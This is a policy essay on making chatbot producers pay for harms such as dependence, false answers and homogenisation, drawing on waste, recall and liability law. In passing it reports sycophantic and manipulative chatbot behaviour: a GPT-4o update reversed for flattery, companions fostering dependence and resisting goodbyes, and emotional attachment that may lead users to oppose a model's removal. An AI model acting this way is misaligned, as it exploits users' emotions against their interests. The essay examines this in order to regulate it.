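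Users can also shape a chatbot. On Character.AI, for example, they write many of the characters. But the company hosts those characters and decides which to promote, so it makes more sense as the producer than a teenager who invents one.

The firms behind an AI system hold different records, according to a review of accountability for AI systems (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026, *LAAF*). The developer has test results, the firm that adapts the model has fine-tuning records, and the firm that builds the app has its logs and design decisions. A regulator that registered only one firm would need a legal right to the others' records.

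The boundaries between these roles are also unclear. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) ask whether a firm that fine-tunes someone else's model is a developer, and how to classify a firm that changes a model's behaviour only through written instructions. They warn that firms would relabel their products or make small design changes to fall outside a definition. Taxing every kind of training could discourage a firm from making a model safer for its own customers.

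### Three chatbots

The producer is easiest to identify when a developer sells its own chatbot. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT and sells the product, so it controls both, holds the usage data and can pay.

The main difficulty is applying the law to a developer in another country. The European Commission says a branch office is not a separate legal entity, so under the packaging rules a foreign manufacturer may have to set up a subsidiary or appoint a representative. A chatbot law could require the same of foreign developers. It could also require app stores and payment companies to stop serving those that refused, although some users would still find the developers' websites.

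A companion app built on a rented model involves two firms. Suppose a six-person company sells a companion called Luna. It pays a large developer for access to its model through an API, a connection that lets the app send text and receive replies.

Luna's owner writes her personality and decides what she remembers, when she sends reminders and how she responds to a goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues' tests of farewells suggest that such choices matter. But the model's developer largely determines how readily it flatters people or makes things up, and Luna's owner cannot retrain the model because it only rents it. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, cautions that small companies serving customers directly may lack the power, access or ability to fix every problem.

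The hardest case is an open-weight model altered by an unknown party. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Someone downloads them, trains the model to discourage users from seeing their friends, and posts the new version under a false name.

If a company builds an app on the altered model, the regulator can charge that company without finding the person who altered the model, just as waste law charges an importer for a foreign manufacturer's packaging. But if people run the model on their own computers, there is no seller, and nobody has a record of how much they use it.

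Charging the original developer would make it pay for changes it didn't make and cannot undo, and might discourage developers from publishing weights. Websites that host models could instead require uploaders to identify themselves, although copies would still spread elsewhere. A fund like the one for insolvent packaging producers could pay for any treatment users needed, but registered firms would then pay for harm they could not have prevented.

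### Charging the developer, the deployer or both

No rule puts control, data and money in the same hands for every chatbot. The main differences are as follows.

| Rule | Control over harmful features | Data | Ability to pay | How firms could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the developer | Strong over guessing and flattery; weak over an app's characters, reminders and goodbyes | Test results, and the text that passes through its servers | Usually good, but not for academic or volunteer groups | Publish the weights and leave others to run the model, or operate from abroad |
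| Charge the deployer | Strong over the product; limited over a rented model | Hours of use, cancellations, complaints and sometimes users' ages | Varies, and many apps may be small | Split into smaller companies, or close and reopen under another name |
| Charge both | Covers the model and the product | The regulator can compare the two firms' figures | One firm can cover the other's debt if the law makes them jointly responsible | Use contracts to pass the bill to the weaker firm |

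A fee on developers may not reach the firm whose design caused the harm. Suppose the law charges €1 a year for each companion user, and Luna has 200,000 users. If the developer of Luna's underlying model gets the bill, it might spread the €200,000 over the ten million people who use the model through other companies' products, including Luna. At 2 cents each, Luna's owner would pay only €4,000, and a company that uses the model in its spreadsheets would pay part of Luna's fee. The developer could charge Luna's owner the full amount instead, but only if it knew which of its customers ran companions.

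A fee on deployers can influence developers indirectly. If deployers paid a lower fee for using a model that guesses less, developers would have a reason to offer one. However, Hopkins and colleagues observe that an app built around one model's quirks can be expensive to move to another. A small deployer that cannot afford to switch may have to pay the higher fee.

Charging both firms gives each a reason to improve the part it controls, but the law must specify how they split the charge. Unclear responsibilities are one reason electronics schemes have failed to support repair and reuse, according to *Rewiring Producer Responsibility for E-Waste* (Hauschke, 2026), a brief for the European Environmental Bureau, a network of campaign groups. The law must also prevent double charging. Under the packaging rules, for example, a producer gets its fee back if a distributor later supplies the packaging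 in another member state.

For dependence, the best default is to charge the company that offers the chatbot to users under its own name, because it controls most of the features suspected of causing dependence and knows how people use them. Model developers should have to give that company and the regulator their test results. The case for charging developers is stronger for false information, because the tendency to guess comes largely from the model.

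### Providers and deployers in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, already assigns duties to different firms in the supply chain. A "provider" develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. A company that sells a chatbot under its own name is therefore a provider rather than a deployer.

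Luna's owner is therefore a provider under the Act, and a care home that buys Luna for its residents is a deployer. The company that trained the underlying model is also a provider, with separate duties for general-purpose models. If a chatbot law charged "deployers" and kept the Act's definition, the care home would have to pay.

The Act also makes some firms responsible for systems they did not build. If a system is high-risk, as many recruitment tools are, a firm becomes its provider by putting its name on it or substantially modifying it. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not foresee it in its assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes its intended purpose. A firm also becomes the provider if it repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. Many companion apps are not high-risk, so these rules would not cover them.

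The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that a firm modifying a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Few companion apps would come close to using a third of the original computing power. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, according to figures that Faivre and Cen cite. The computing power needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so a company that trained the whole model on another 100 million tokens would use about 1/150,000 of the original amount. It would need about 5 trillion tokens to reach a third.

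Such a test may suit rules about a model's general capabilities, but it would miss changes that affect how dependent users become. Kirk and colleagues made a Llama model warmer, and its users more attached, without retraining it. The test in a chatbot scheme should instead be whether a firm has given the model a new name, personality or purpose.

### Small apps and the cost of registering

A revenue threshold could exempt some of the riskiest products, because a small company can easily build a companion chatbot on a rented model. In the study that JCOTS cites, companion chatbots handled simulated adolescent emergencies much worse than general-purpose ones. That is evidence about companion chatbots rather than about small companies.

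A threshold based on hours of use would catch more of them. A companion chatbot whose 50,000 users each spend two hours a day on it is used for 100,000 hours a day, as much as a general chatbot whose million users each spend six minutes. Hours are a poor measure of harm but adequate for deciding which companies a regulator should look at. To stop a company from splitting up to stay under the threshold, the regulator could add together the figures of firms under common control, as the EU does when deciding whether a company is a micro-enterprise.

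Packaging law can also exempt a small company while keeping someone responsible for its product. If a brand owner has fewer than ten employees and no more than €2 million in annual turnover or assets, responsibility for the packaging's design passes to its supplier, as long as the supplier is in the same country. A chatbot law could likewise make model developers responsible for apps that the smallest companies build on their models. Developers would then have a reason to check what those apps do, but some might stop serving small customers.

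The opposite worry is that compliance costs protect large firms from competition. If registering and reporting cost every company £5,000 a year, an app with 2,000 users would pay £2.50 per user, while one with 50 million would pay a hundredth of a penny per user. Faivre and Cen argue that a tax is easier on small firms than most AI rules, because small firms already know how to file taxes. But Faivre and Cen also warn that large AI firms could lobby for exemptions and shift the cost to smaller deployers.

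A legislature could reduce both problems by requiring every company that offers a chatbot to register but charging only those above a threshold. A small company would register for free by giving its name, a contact, the model it uses and its approximate number of users. App stores could then refuse any chatbot without a registration number, and the regulator would know about a small companion app before it grew large enough for its company to owe a fee.

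## Choosing what producers must take back or repair

A law that names the producer of a chatbot must also specify what that producer has to do. For physical goods, governments often impose a take-back duty, which requires producers to collect used products and have them reused, recycled or safely disposed of. A chatbot leaves no used product to collect, so legislators would need other duties in its place.

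### Take-back duties for waste

Take-back laws usually try to make returning a product easy. Under the EU's e-waste directive, a shop that sells a customer a new kettle must accept the old one for free. Shops with at least 400 square metres of electronics must also accept items up to 25 cm long from people who buy nothing.

A recovery target sets the share of collected waste that producers must recycle or put to some other use. For fridges, the directive requires them to recycle or prepare for reuse 80% of the collected weight. A country can meet this target without recycling most of its discarded fridges. If it collects 50 of every 100 tonnes and recycles 80% of that, it recycles only 40 tonnes. Operators record the weight of waste entering and leaving each plant to prove that it was treated.

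A deposit-refund scheme gives customers a reason to return the product. In Germany, customers pay a 25-cent deposit on most single-use bottles and cans and get it back when they return them, as the great majority do. The deposit is several times the British disposal fee on the glass lemonade bottle, and the refund goes to the person who decides where the bottle ends up.

A take-back duty can require producers to organise the work or only to pay for it. Under an individual duty, each manufacturer is responsible for its own products. Under a collective duty, producers usually divide the cost by market share, which weakens the incentive to design better products.

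### Returning a fridge in Japan

Japan's Home Appliance Recycling Law took effect in April 2001 for air conditioners, televisions, fridges and washing machines. The government added freezers in 2004 and clothes dryers in 2009. When a household replaces a fridge, the shop that sells the new one must take the old one, even if the household bought it elsewhere. A household that isn't buying a replacement can return the fridge to the shop that sold it.

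The family pays the shop for transport and the manufacturer a recycling fee, which was 4,600 yen for a fridge when the scheme began. The law limits this fee to the cost of efficient recycling. The shop fills in a numbered ticket that goes with the fridge to the manufacturer, and the family can use the number to check online that the fridge arrived.

The manufacturer must accept the fridge at a designated depot and recycle it. Workers at the plant remove the refrigerant gas and dismantle the fridge, and machines shred and sort the rest. At least 70% of the total weight of fridges treated, an average of 49 kg for fridges of this size, must become parts or materials that someone else will take.

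Japan makes manufacturers organise the recycling of home appliances but makes customers pay for it when they discard them. Each manufacturer is responsible for its own brand, although the companies have formed two groups that share recycling plants. A designated body handles appliances from small manufacturers and those whose manufacturer no longer exists or cannot be identified. Manufacturers can learn from the plants which designs are hard to dismantle. However, customers can avoid the fee by dumping an appliance or giving it to an unlicensed collector. Japan has included the recycling charge in the purchase price of home computers sold since October 2003.

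### What a chatbot company cannot collect

A chatbot's answer is harder to take back than a fridge because people can copy it. When a student puts the answer in an essay or repeats it to a friend, the company cannot find those new copies, and deleting the original conversation does not remove them.

People harmed by a chatbot can't be treated like returned waste either, because they can refuse treatment and some recover without it. A recovery target for patients would also encourage clinics to favor the mildest cases.

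Most chatbot companies keep the model on their own servers, so they can change or withdraw it without users returning anything. This can prevent further harm but does not repair harm already done. A law could combine recalls with duties to correct false answers, pay for treatment and close services in an orderly way. These duties would do little about homogenisation, because it involves no single answer to correct and no illness to treat.

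### China's rules on human-like AI

China already imposes some of these duties. Five government bodies published the rules in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, and exclude customer service, work assistants and education. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the duties most relevant to dependence:

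- Companies must not flatter users to the point of inducing dependence and damaging their real relationships.
- They must tell users that they are talking to AI, remind those who show signs of dependence, and warn anyone who has used the service for two hours without a break.
- If a user's life is in danger, the company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.
- When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and must not try to prolong the conversation.
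- A company that finds a major safety risk must act, for example by restricting or suspending the service, and keep records.

The rules also ban virtual partners and family members for minors. Companies must submit a safety assessment before launching a service and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that they have done so.

The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is trivial for a large company, but regulators can also order a company to stop providing the service. Before the rules took effect, ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would shut down the personalised characters on Doubao and Qwen, two of China's most popular chatbots. The rules probably contributed, but an analyst quoted in the state-run Global Times suggested that the companies also wanted to cut spending on unprofitable features (Ma and Zhang,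 2026, *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*).

The closures may not have reduced dependence. Doubao's notice directed users to a separate companion app, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026).

### Recalling a chatbot

In *From Bans to Recalls*, a May 2026 policy brief for the Brookings Institution, the legal scholar Gaia Bernstein proposes giving an American regulator the power to recall companion chatbots. She compares them to drugs and medical devices, which companies must show to be safe before selling. She would eventually require similar approval for new companions, but she considers recalls more urgent because so many companions are already in use.

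A carmaker can fix some faults by sending new software to its cars, and Bernstein argues that a chatbot company could likewise change or disable a harmful feature remotely. Companies would have to report harm to users and changes in how people use their products. A recalled chatbot could return to the market once the company had made it safe. Bernstein expects most recalls to be voluntary, as they are for cars and medical devices, because companies would know the regulator could force them to act. No American regulator has this power over companion chatbots today.

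Bernstein also argues that proposed bans on companion chatbots for minors amount to recalls, because companies could offer redesigned products. The comparison fits a New York bill that lists unsafe features, such as emotional appeals, better than it fits the GUARD Act, a federal bill that would bar minors from companions in general. A car recall starts with a defect in a particular model, but a general age limit would also remove companions in which nobody had found a defect. A company could bring one back for minors only by redesigning it so that it was no longer a companion.

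Approval before sale may be too slow for chatbots. An earlier Brookings commentary, *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025), reports that medical devices usually take about seven years to reach the market. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for 641 days. Bernstein would also require companies to show that an AI companion does not displace human relationships, and trials lasting a few weeks cannot establish that.

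A recall needs a clear trigger. A regulator could order a recall if a chatbot repeatedly failed a published safety test, such as the simulated emergencies that JCOTS described, or if reports of serious harm were much more common than for similar products. An independent tester would confirm that the recall was complete by repeating the failed test on every product that used the model.

Checking the version number would not be enough, because from September 2025 ChatGPT could switch users to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, whichever model they had chosen. A withdrawn model can also remain available elsewhere. Wu noted that after OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, a snapshot from November 2024 remained listed for companies that build their own products. A recall limited to ChatGPT would have missed those products. It would also miss any copies of an open-weight model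 that people run at home.

### When withdrawal causes distress

OpenAI has withdrawn versions of GPT-4o more than once. In April 2025 it reversed an update within days because the update had made the model too flattering. On 7 August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, then restored access to GPT-4o after users protested. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February.

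Wu collected 61,846 posts that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, and 28% complained that nothing else was equivalent. One user had named the chatbot Rui and felt that he was no longer himself without GPT-4o, according to *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026). A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) described crying all morning.

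These posts show that withdrawal upset some users, but not how many or how badly. Only 6,270 accounts wrote the posts in Wu's collection, and people who didn't mind the change had little reason to use the hashtag. Wu used an AI model to sort the posts and has only partly checked the results.

Users' protests also do not prove that a model should stay. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers the attachment behind such protests a safety concern in itself, because a model tuned to people's emotions may lead them to oppose its removal.

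On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company removed erotic role-play for users worldwide. Companions that had flirted with users now told them to change the subject. On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before February restore the old version.

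De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. Posts containing phrases related to poor mental health rose from 4 out of 3,072 before the update to 63 out of 9,721 after it. Their share of posts rose fivefold but stayed below 1%. The forums also became much busier, so different people may have been posting. When the researchers read 100 posts related to serious mental health problems, 34 explicitly described such problems and 32 blamed changes to Replika.

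To test cause and effect, the researchers asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Those told their companion had turned cold scored 51 out of 100 for mourning, while those told they could also restore the old version scored 39. Those told nothing had changed scored between 8 and 16. People may not predict their own feelings well, but random assignment makes it likely that the option to go back caused the drop from 51 to 39.

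A regulator cannot let users keep an old version that encourages suicide. It should require the company to remove that behaviour at once and help users cope with the change. If the problem is excessive warmth, the company could stop offering the old version to new users and give existing users several months to adjust. Bernstein argues that delay makes products harder to change because more people become attached to them. The distress over GPT-4o and Replika supports acting early, but it also suggests that suddenly recalling an established companion is risky.

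### Correcting and labelling answers

A duty to correct false information can work only when an error is confirmed and the company can find it in its records. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 people the wrong deadline for claiming a benefit. The company corrects the fault, searches its logs and messages everyone affected. If 6,000 of them still use their accounts and half of those users open the message, 3,000 people learn of the mistake.

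The company should have to report the 3,000 people it reached rather than the 10,000 messages it sent. An independent tester should also ask the question again in different words to check that the fault is gone. Even then, the correction would miss anyone who heard the wrong date from a friend. Some people who read it would probably still believe the original answer, as psychologists have often found with other kinds of misinformation. The company would also have to search private conversations, so this duty is best reserved for errors that could cause serious loss.

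A company can attach a label to every answer without first finding an error, and an inspector can easily check that the label is there. But a label that identifies text as AI-generated does not show whether the text is true, and people may remove the label when they copy the text.

Labels are also unlikely to reduce dependence much. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, review psychological research and conclude that users usually know a companion is artificial but can still become emotionally involved with it. A pop-up reminding users that the companion is artificial may interrupt a long session, but it is unlikely to end an attachment.

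### Paying for support and treatment

A chatbot should direct users to crisis support as soon as they mention suicide, but treatment at the producer's expense should begin with a clinician's assessment. A chatbot cannot establish that someone is ill or that using it caused the illness.

Fraser and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's figures that people have more than a million conversations about suicide with ChatGPT each week. China's requirement to notify a guardian or emergency contact might save lives, but it might also discourage people from confiding in a chatbot, especially if they fear that person. A company could prove that it had provided crisis support by showing how often its chatbot responded correctly in tests and how quickly it connected users to a person.

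Producers should pay collectively for treatment, and health services should provide it. A company that ran its own clinic would have to judge whether its product had made the patient ill, and might treat the patient with another chatbot. Health services could report how many patients they treated and how those patients were six months later, without identifying them to producers.

The money would not reach people who never seek help, including those who are content with their dependence. Companies might also treat the payment as permission to leave their chatbots unchanged. Producers in waste schemes have often paid for waste treatment without redesigning their products, so the duty to pay would work best alongside a power to order recalls.

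### Closing a service

A company should have to follow a closure plan when it ends a service, retires a widely used model, or becomes insolvent. Users need notice, a copy of their conversations, and somewhere to get help. To prove it followed the plan, the company could provide dated notices, records showing that the export tool worked, and an independent check that it had deleted the remaining data.

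China requires companies to announce a closure in advance where possible and to let users copy and delete their conversations. But the rules set no minimum notice period, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text (*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026).

Qwen told users six days ahead that it would disable human-like characters and that they would then lose their settings and past conversations (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*). Doubao gave 12 days' notice, but Ma and Zhang report that its users could view and export their data until 15 October. Some users of the two services objected to losing a long-time companion.

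Ninety days' notice would be a reasonable starting point for companions, although nobody appears to have tested how much notice helps. Exported conversations would give users a record but would not preserve the companion's behaviour. They could also help users recreate the companion on another service and remain dependent on it.

An insolvent company may be unable to pay for an orderly closure. A regulator could adapt the deposit-refund idea by collecting a deposit in advance and returning it once the company completes its closure plan. If the company didn't complete the plan, the regulator could use the deposit to pay another firm to keep the app running for 90 days. For a companion app with 50,000 users and running costs of £1 per user per month, this would cost £150,000.

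If a developer retires a model at two weeks' notice, an app built on it might be unable to give its own users three months' notice. The developer would therefore need to give the app's owner at least as much notice as the law requires for users.

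## Dividing the harm among producers

Before a regulator can charge producers for the harm their chatbots cause, it has to know the total harm and each producer's share of it. A trial that compares users with non-users can estimate the total without distinguishing between companies' chatbots. Finding the shares takes different evidence. A test that compares the chatbots can rank them, but it may not show that any of them made anyone ill.

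### How much harm chatbots caused

Epidemiologists have long faced this problem with smoking, because some smokers would have become ill anyway. They estimate an attributable fraction, the share of all cases that would not have occurred without the exposure. For chatbots, the formula is:

attributable fraction = *p*(*RR* − 1) ÷ [1 + *p*(*RR* − 1)]

Here *p* is the proportion of people who use chatbots. *RR*, the relative risk, is users' risk of harm divided by the risk they would have had without chatbots.

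Suppose a country spends €330 million a year on care for a condition that chatbots make more likely. Half the population uses chatbots, and the relative risk is 1.2. Without chatbots, care for each half of the population would cost €150 million. Chatbots raise the cost for users by 20%, to €180 million, so they account for €30 million, about 9% of the total.

That result depends on the relative risk. If the evidence is consistent with any value from 1.0 to 1.4, the cost due to chatbots could be anywhere from zero to €55 million. Narrowing that range would take a very large study. If 1% of non-users need care in a year, researchers would need about 43,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a relative risk of 1.2. Kirk and colleagues' trial of warm and cold chatbots had 2,028 participants in total.

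The relative risk must also be causal. If lonely people are more likely both to use chatbots and to need care, a survey might find a relative risk of 1.4 when the true effect of chatbots is 1.2. The regulator would then charge producers €55 million for €30 million of harm.

Researchers can adjust the relative risk for loneliness, but they then need a different formula, because the one above assumes that users and non-users would otherwise have had the same risk. The epidemiologist Olli Miettinen published a suitable version in 1974, which multiplies the proportion of patients who are users by (*RR* − 1) ÷ *RR*.

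The regulator must also decide who counts as a user. JCOTS cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots, but only 14% used them for companionship or emotional support. If *p* were 0.14 and the relative risk stayed at 1.2, the cost due to chatbots would fall from €30 million to €9 million. People who seek emotional support from chatbots may well face a higher relative risk, so researchers should measure *p* and the relative risk for the same group.

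The bill would be smaller if producers paid only for harm that better design would have prevented. If safer chatbots had a relative risk of 1.1, care for users would cost €165 million instead of €180 million. Producers would then pay the €15 million difference rather than the full €30 million.

Attributable fractions for different causes can add up to more than 100%. If someone became ill only because isolation and chatbot use acted together, removing either would have prevented the illness, so the case counts fully towards both. A government that billed chatbot companies and social networks separately for their attributable fractions could therefore collect more than the care cost.

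### Splitting the total among three producers

Suppose producers A, B and C supply all the chatbots in the country and together caused the €30 million of harm. An hour with C's chatbot does six times as much harm as an hour with A's or B's.

| Producer | Share of use | Harm per hour | Bill by use | Bill by harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1 | €18 million | €12 million |
| B | 30% | 1 | €9 million | €6 million |
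| C | 10% | 6 | €3 million | €12 million |

To divide the bill by harm, the regulator multiplies each producer's share of use by its harm per hour. This gives 60 for A, 30 for B and 60 for C, a total of 150. C therefore owes 60/150 of the bill, or €12 million.

The choice of method affects how much C gains from improving its chatbot. If C halved its harm per hour, total harm would fall by €6 million. C would save the whole €6 million if the regulator divided the bill by harm, but only €600,000 if it divided the bill by use, because most of the saving would go to A and B.

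Harm rates are much harder to measure than hours, but even a rough estimate can improve the split. If the regulator knew only that C's harm rate was between three and nine times A's, C's share of €30 million would be between €7.5 million and €15 million. The lower figure is still more than twice what C would pay by use.

### When two chatbots cause the same harm

In this example, another €6 million of harm occurs only when people use both A and C. For instance, A might persuade users that their friends treat them badly, and C might then provide enough company that they stop seeing those friends.

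Courts commonly ask whether harm would have occurred "but for" the defendant's actions. Without A there would have been no harm, so A's share is €6 million. The same is true of C, so the two shares add up to €12 million, twice the harm done.

Suppose instead that either chatbot alone would have caused the €6 million of harm, because both gave the same people the same false medical advice. Without A, those people would still have received the advice from C, so A's but-for share is zero. C's share is zero for the same reason, so neither producer pays.

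The Shapley value, which the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, avoids both results. The regulator imagines the producers entering the market one at a time, notes how much harm each adds when it arrives, and averages over every possible order:

producer's share = total harm it adds across all orders ÷ number of orders

Three producers can arrive in six orders. If the harm requires both A's and C's chatbots, A adds €6 million whenever it arrives after C. That happens in three of the six orders, so A adds €3 million on average. If either chatbot is enough to cause the harm, A adds €6 million whenever it arrives before C, which also happens in three orders. In both cases A and C owe €3 million each. B never adds any of this harm, so it owes nothing. The shares always add up to the total harm.

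The arithmetic is simple, but the regulator would have to know how much harm every combination of producers would cause. Three producers make eight combinations, counting the one with no producers, and 20 make more than a million. Nobody can observe a country where only producers A and C operate, so the regulator would have to estimate the harm with a statistical model, which the companies would dispute.

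Companies could also change how the harm is divided by splitting themselves up. Suppose the harm requires both A and C, and C's owner splits C into two apps, either of which causes the harm when combined with A. A's share rises to €4 million, and the two apps owe €1 million each. To prevent this, the regulator would have to treat companies with the same owner as one producer.

### Why the data fall short

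Attributing harm in practice is harder than in the example because people use several chatbots. Someone might spend three hours working on a spreadsheet with A and 20 minutes asking C whether to leave a partner. A accounts for 90% of that person's chatbot time, but C probably had more effect on the relationship. Each company also sees only the conversations on its own service.

A single chatbot can also combine parts from several firms. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, imagine an employee who tells a workplace mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and an open-weight model writes the reply. As a result, the employer receives a formal report about an employee who was briefly stressed.

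Each part of a system may have worked as its maker intended. Neumann and Singh compare such systems to a blended soup, because the fault may lie in the combination and nobody can take one ingredient out. They want auditors to test how the parts interact. Replacing one part at a time would not be enough, because it repeats the but-for test, which can miss a harm that either of two parts would cause alone.

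Models sometimes change within days, as GPT-4o did. A patient who seeks help in March may have used several versions of the same chatbot since autumn, and an annual average could hide the version that caused the harm.

A chatbot can appear more dangerous than it is if vulnerable people are more likely to choose it. Suppose C's users need care six times as often as A's, but C attracts people who would need care three times as often whichever chatbot they used. C's users would then need care only twice as often as similar users of A. Adjusting for this would reduce C's share of the €30 million from €12 million to about €5.5 million.

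Random assignment solves this problem, and technology companies already use it to test new features on some of their users. A regulator could require chatbot companies to hand over the results of these tests. The results would show the effect of a feature within one product, but comparing products from different companies would require a trial that randomly assigned people to different companies' chatbots.

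Text that a chatbot has written is hard to trace. A developer can adjust a model's choice of words to leave a statistical pattern that software can detect, but rewriting or translating the text can remove the pattern. A person who uses a word such as "meticulous" may also have picked it up from ChatGPT, another chatbot or a colleague.

Effects pass between people, so non-users are an imperfect comparison group. Suppose chatbots also raise non-users' care costs by 10%, perhaps because friends who use chatbots spend less time with them. Researchers comparing users with non-users could still find a relative risk of 1.2 and estimate the harm at €30 million, when the true figure would be about €57 million.

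The records that would help most are private. JCOTS found that commercial chatbots lack independent safety testing and incident reporting. It also found that because companies control the data, governments and researchers must collect their own, slowly and often indirectly. It cites a New York Times investigation that documented more than 50 psychological crises associated with chatbots. Such a list cannot show which company's product is most dangerous, because the most widely used chatbot may appear most often even if it is the safest.

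Giving a regulator everyone's conversations would expose people's intimate secrets. A national statistics office could instead link the hours that consenting users spend on each chatbot to their health records and publish only totals, although people who consent may differ from those who refuse. Faivre and Cen suggest that a tax on data centres' water or energy use could fund a database of mental health incidents related to chatbots.

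### How well each harm can be divided

Dependence is the harm for which researchers could most plausibly estimate both the total and each producer's share. They can randomly assign people to chatbots, and clinics can ask patients which chatbots they used. But no trial has measured how much chatbots increase the need for treatment, so the total is still unknown. A regulator could roughly estimate the shares sooner by combining each chatbot's hours of use with tests of how it handles crises and users saying goodbye, but it would have to check that the test scores predict harm to real users.

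Each producer's share of false answers can be measured, even though the total damage from **false information** probably can't be. Suppose users ask A 600 million factual questions a year and it gets 5% wrong, while users ask C 100 million and it gets 20% wrong. A gives 30 million false answers and C gives 20 million, so A is responsible for 60% of them even though C is less reliable.

This count treats a wrong football score the same as a wrong drug dose, so a regulator would need to give more weight to dangerous subjects. The regulator would also need to know how often people ask about each subject, because a benchmark measures only how often a chatbot gets the benchmark's own questions wrong. Tracing individual cases to a producer is less promising, since even court records identified the AI tool in only a fifth of the American cases involving lawyers.

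For **homogenisation**, each producer's share of the harm is easier to estimate than the total, because uniformity is a relationship between texts. If chatbots A, B and C have 60%, 30% and 10% of use in a country, the chance that two random chatbot-assisted texts both came from A is 36%, from B 9% and from C 1%. If texts resemble each other only when they come from the same chatbot, A is responsible for 36/46 of the similarity, or 78%.

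Texts from different chatbots may instead be as similar as texts from the same chatbot, which is close to what Jiang and colleagues found. In that case, the harm from a pair with one text from A and one from B requires both producers, so the Shapley value divides it equally between them. Adding up all the pairs gives 60% for A, 30% for B and 10% for C, the same as their shares of use. A's share would therefore lie between 60% and 78%, depending on how similar the different chatbots' texts are. But nobody knows what the lost variety is worth, so these percentages can't be used to calculate how much money each producer owes.

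### Market shares in the DES cases

Courts have sometimes divided the cost of a harm among producers without knowing which one caused each injury. Doctors prescribed DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriage, and Judith Sindell's mother took it while pregnant with her. Sindell later developed a bladder tumour, which she blamed on the drug. About 200 companies had made DES, and she could not establish which one had made her mother's pills.

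In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed the plaintiff to sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market. Each would pay its market share of the damages unless it proved that it could not have made the pills in question. The court later made clear that no company had to cover another's share, so a plaintiff who sued companies with 90% of the market could recover only 90% of the damages.

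A company might pay in one case for pills that a competitor had made and pay nothing in another for its own. Over many cases these errors should roughly cancel out, because the companies' pills had the same formula and carried the same risk. The errors would not cancel out for A, B and C, because C would pay €3 million for €12 million of harm if payments were based on market share. Similarly, the Ohio Supreme Court refused to apply market-share liability to asbestos in *Goldman v. Johns-Manville Sales Corp.* (1987) because some asbestos products were more dangerous than others.

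The evidence that DES caused harm was also unusually strong. In 1971, doctors in Boston reported on eight young women with a rare vaginal cancer. Seven of their mothers had taken DES during pregnancy, while none of the 32 mothers in the comparison group had. Market shares helped the court decide who should pay, but the court could not have used them to determine whether DES was harmful.

Market shares might still work for chatbots that carry nearly the same risk. If ten apps pass users' factual questions to the same rented model without changing its answers, those answers should be about equally reliable, and the regulator could divide the cost of errors among the apps in proportion to the number of questions each handles.

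### Branded and unbranded litter

Plastic litter sometimes carries the name of the company responsible. *Global producer responsibility for plastic pollution* (Cowger et al., 2024) used five years of data from volunteers who collected litter in 84 countries and recorded the brands. Half of the items had no identifiable brand. Of the branded items, 56 companies accounted for more than half, and Coca-Cola had the largest share, at 11%.

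About half the litter is unbranded, so Coca-Cola's 11% of branded items is about 5.5% of all the litter. If governments charged companies only for their branded items, nobody would pay for the unbranded half. If governments divided the whole cost by shares of branded items, Coca-Cola would pay 11% of it, which would be fair only if unbranded litter came from the same companies in the same proportions. Almost all chatbot text is similarly unbranded, so a regulator that charged only for text it could trace might mainly charge developers that had agreed to mark theirs.

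Cowger and colleagues also found that a company's share of branded litter rose roughly in line with its share of plastic production, although food and drink companies produced more litter than their output would suggest. Production is therefore a reasonable starting point for dividing the cost of litter. No comparable study has shown that harm from chatbots rises in line with their use. If one did, any company whose chatbots caused much more harm than their use would suggest would deserve a larger share of the cost.

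### Europe's wastewater charge

The European Union is trying to divide responsibility for a more diffuse harm. Traces of medicines and cosmetics pass through ordinary sewage works into rivers, and a 2024 directive requires large plants to add a treatment stage to remove them. According to the text on EUR-Lex, producers of human medicines and cosmetics must pay at least 80% of the cost through an EPR scheme by the end of 2028.

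Each producer's contribution depends on how much of a substance it sells and how hazardous that substance is in wastewater. This is the same calculation as multiplying a chatbot's use by its harm rate. The directive exempts producers that sell less than one tonne of these substances a year, as well as substances that break down quickly. It requires producers to report quantities and hazards every year.

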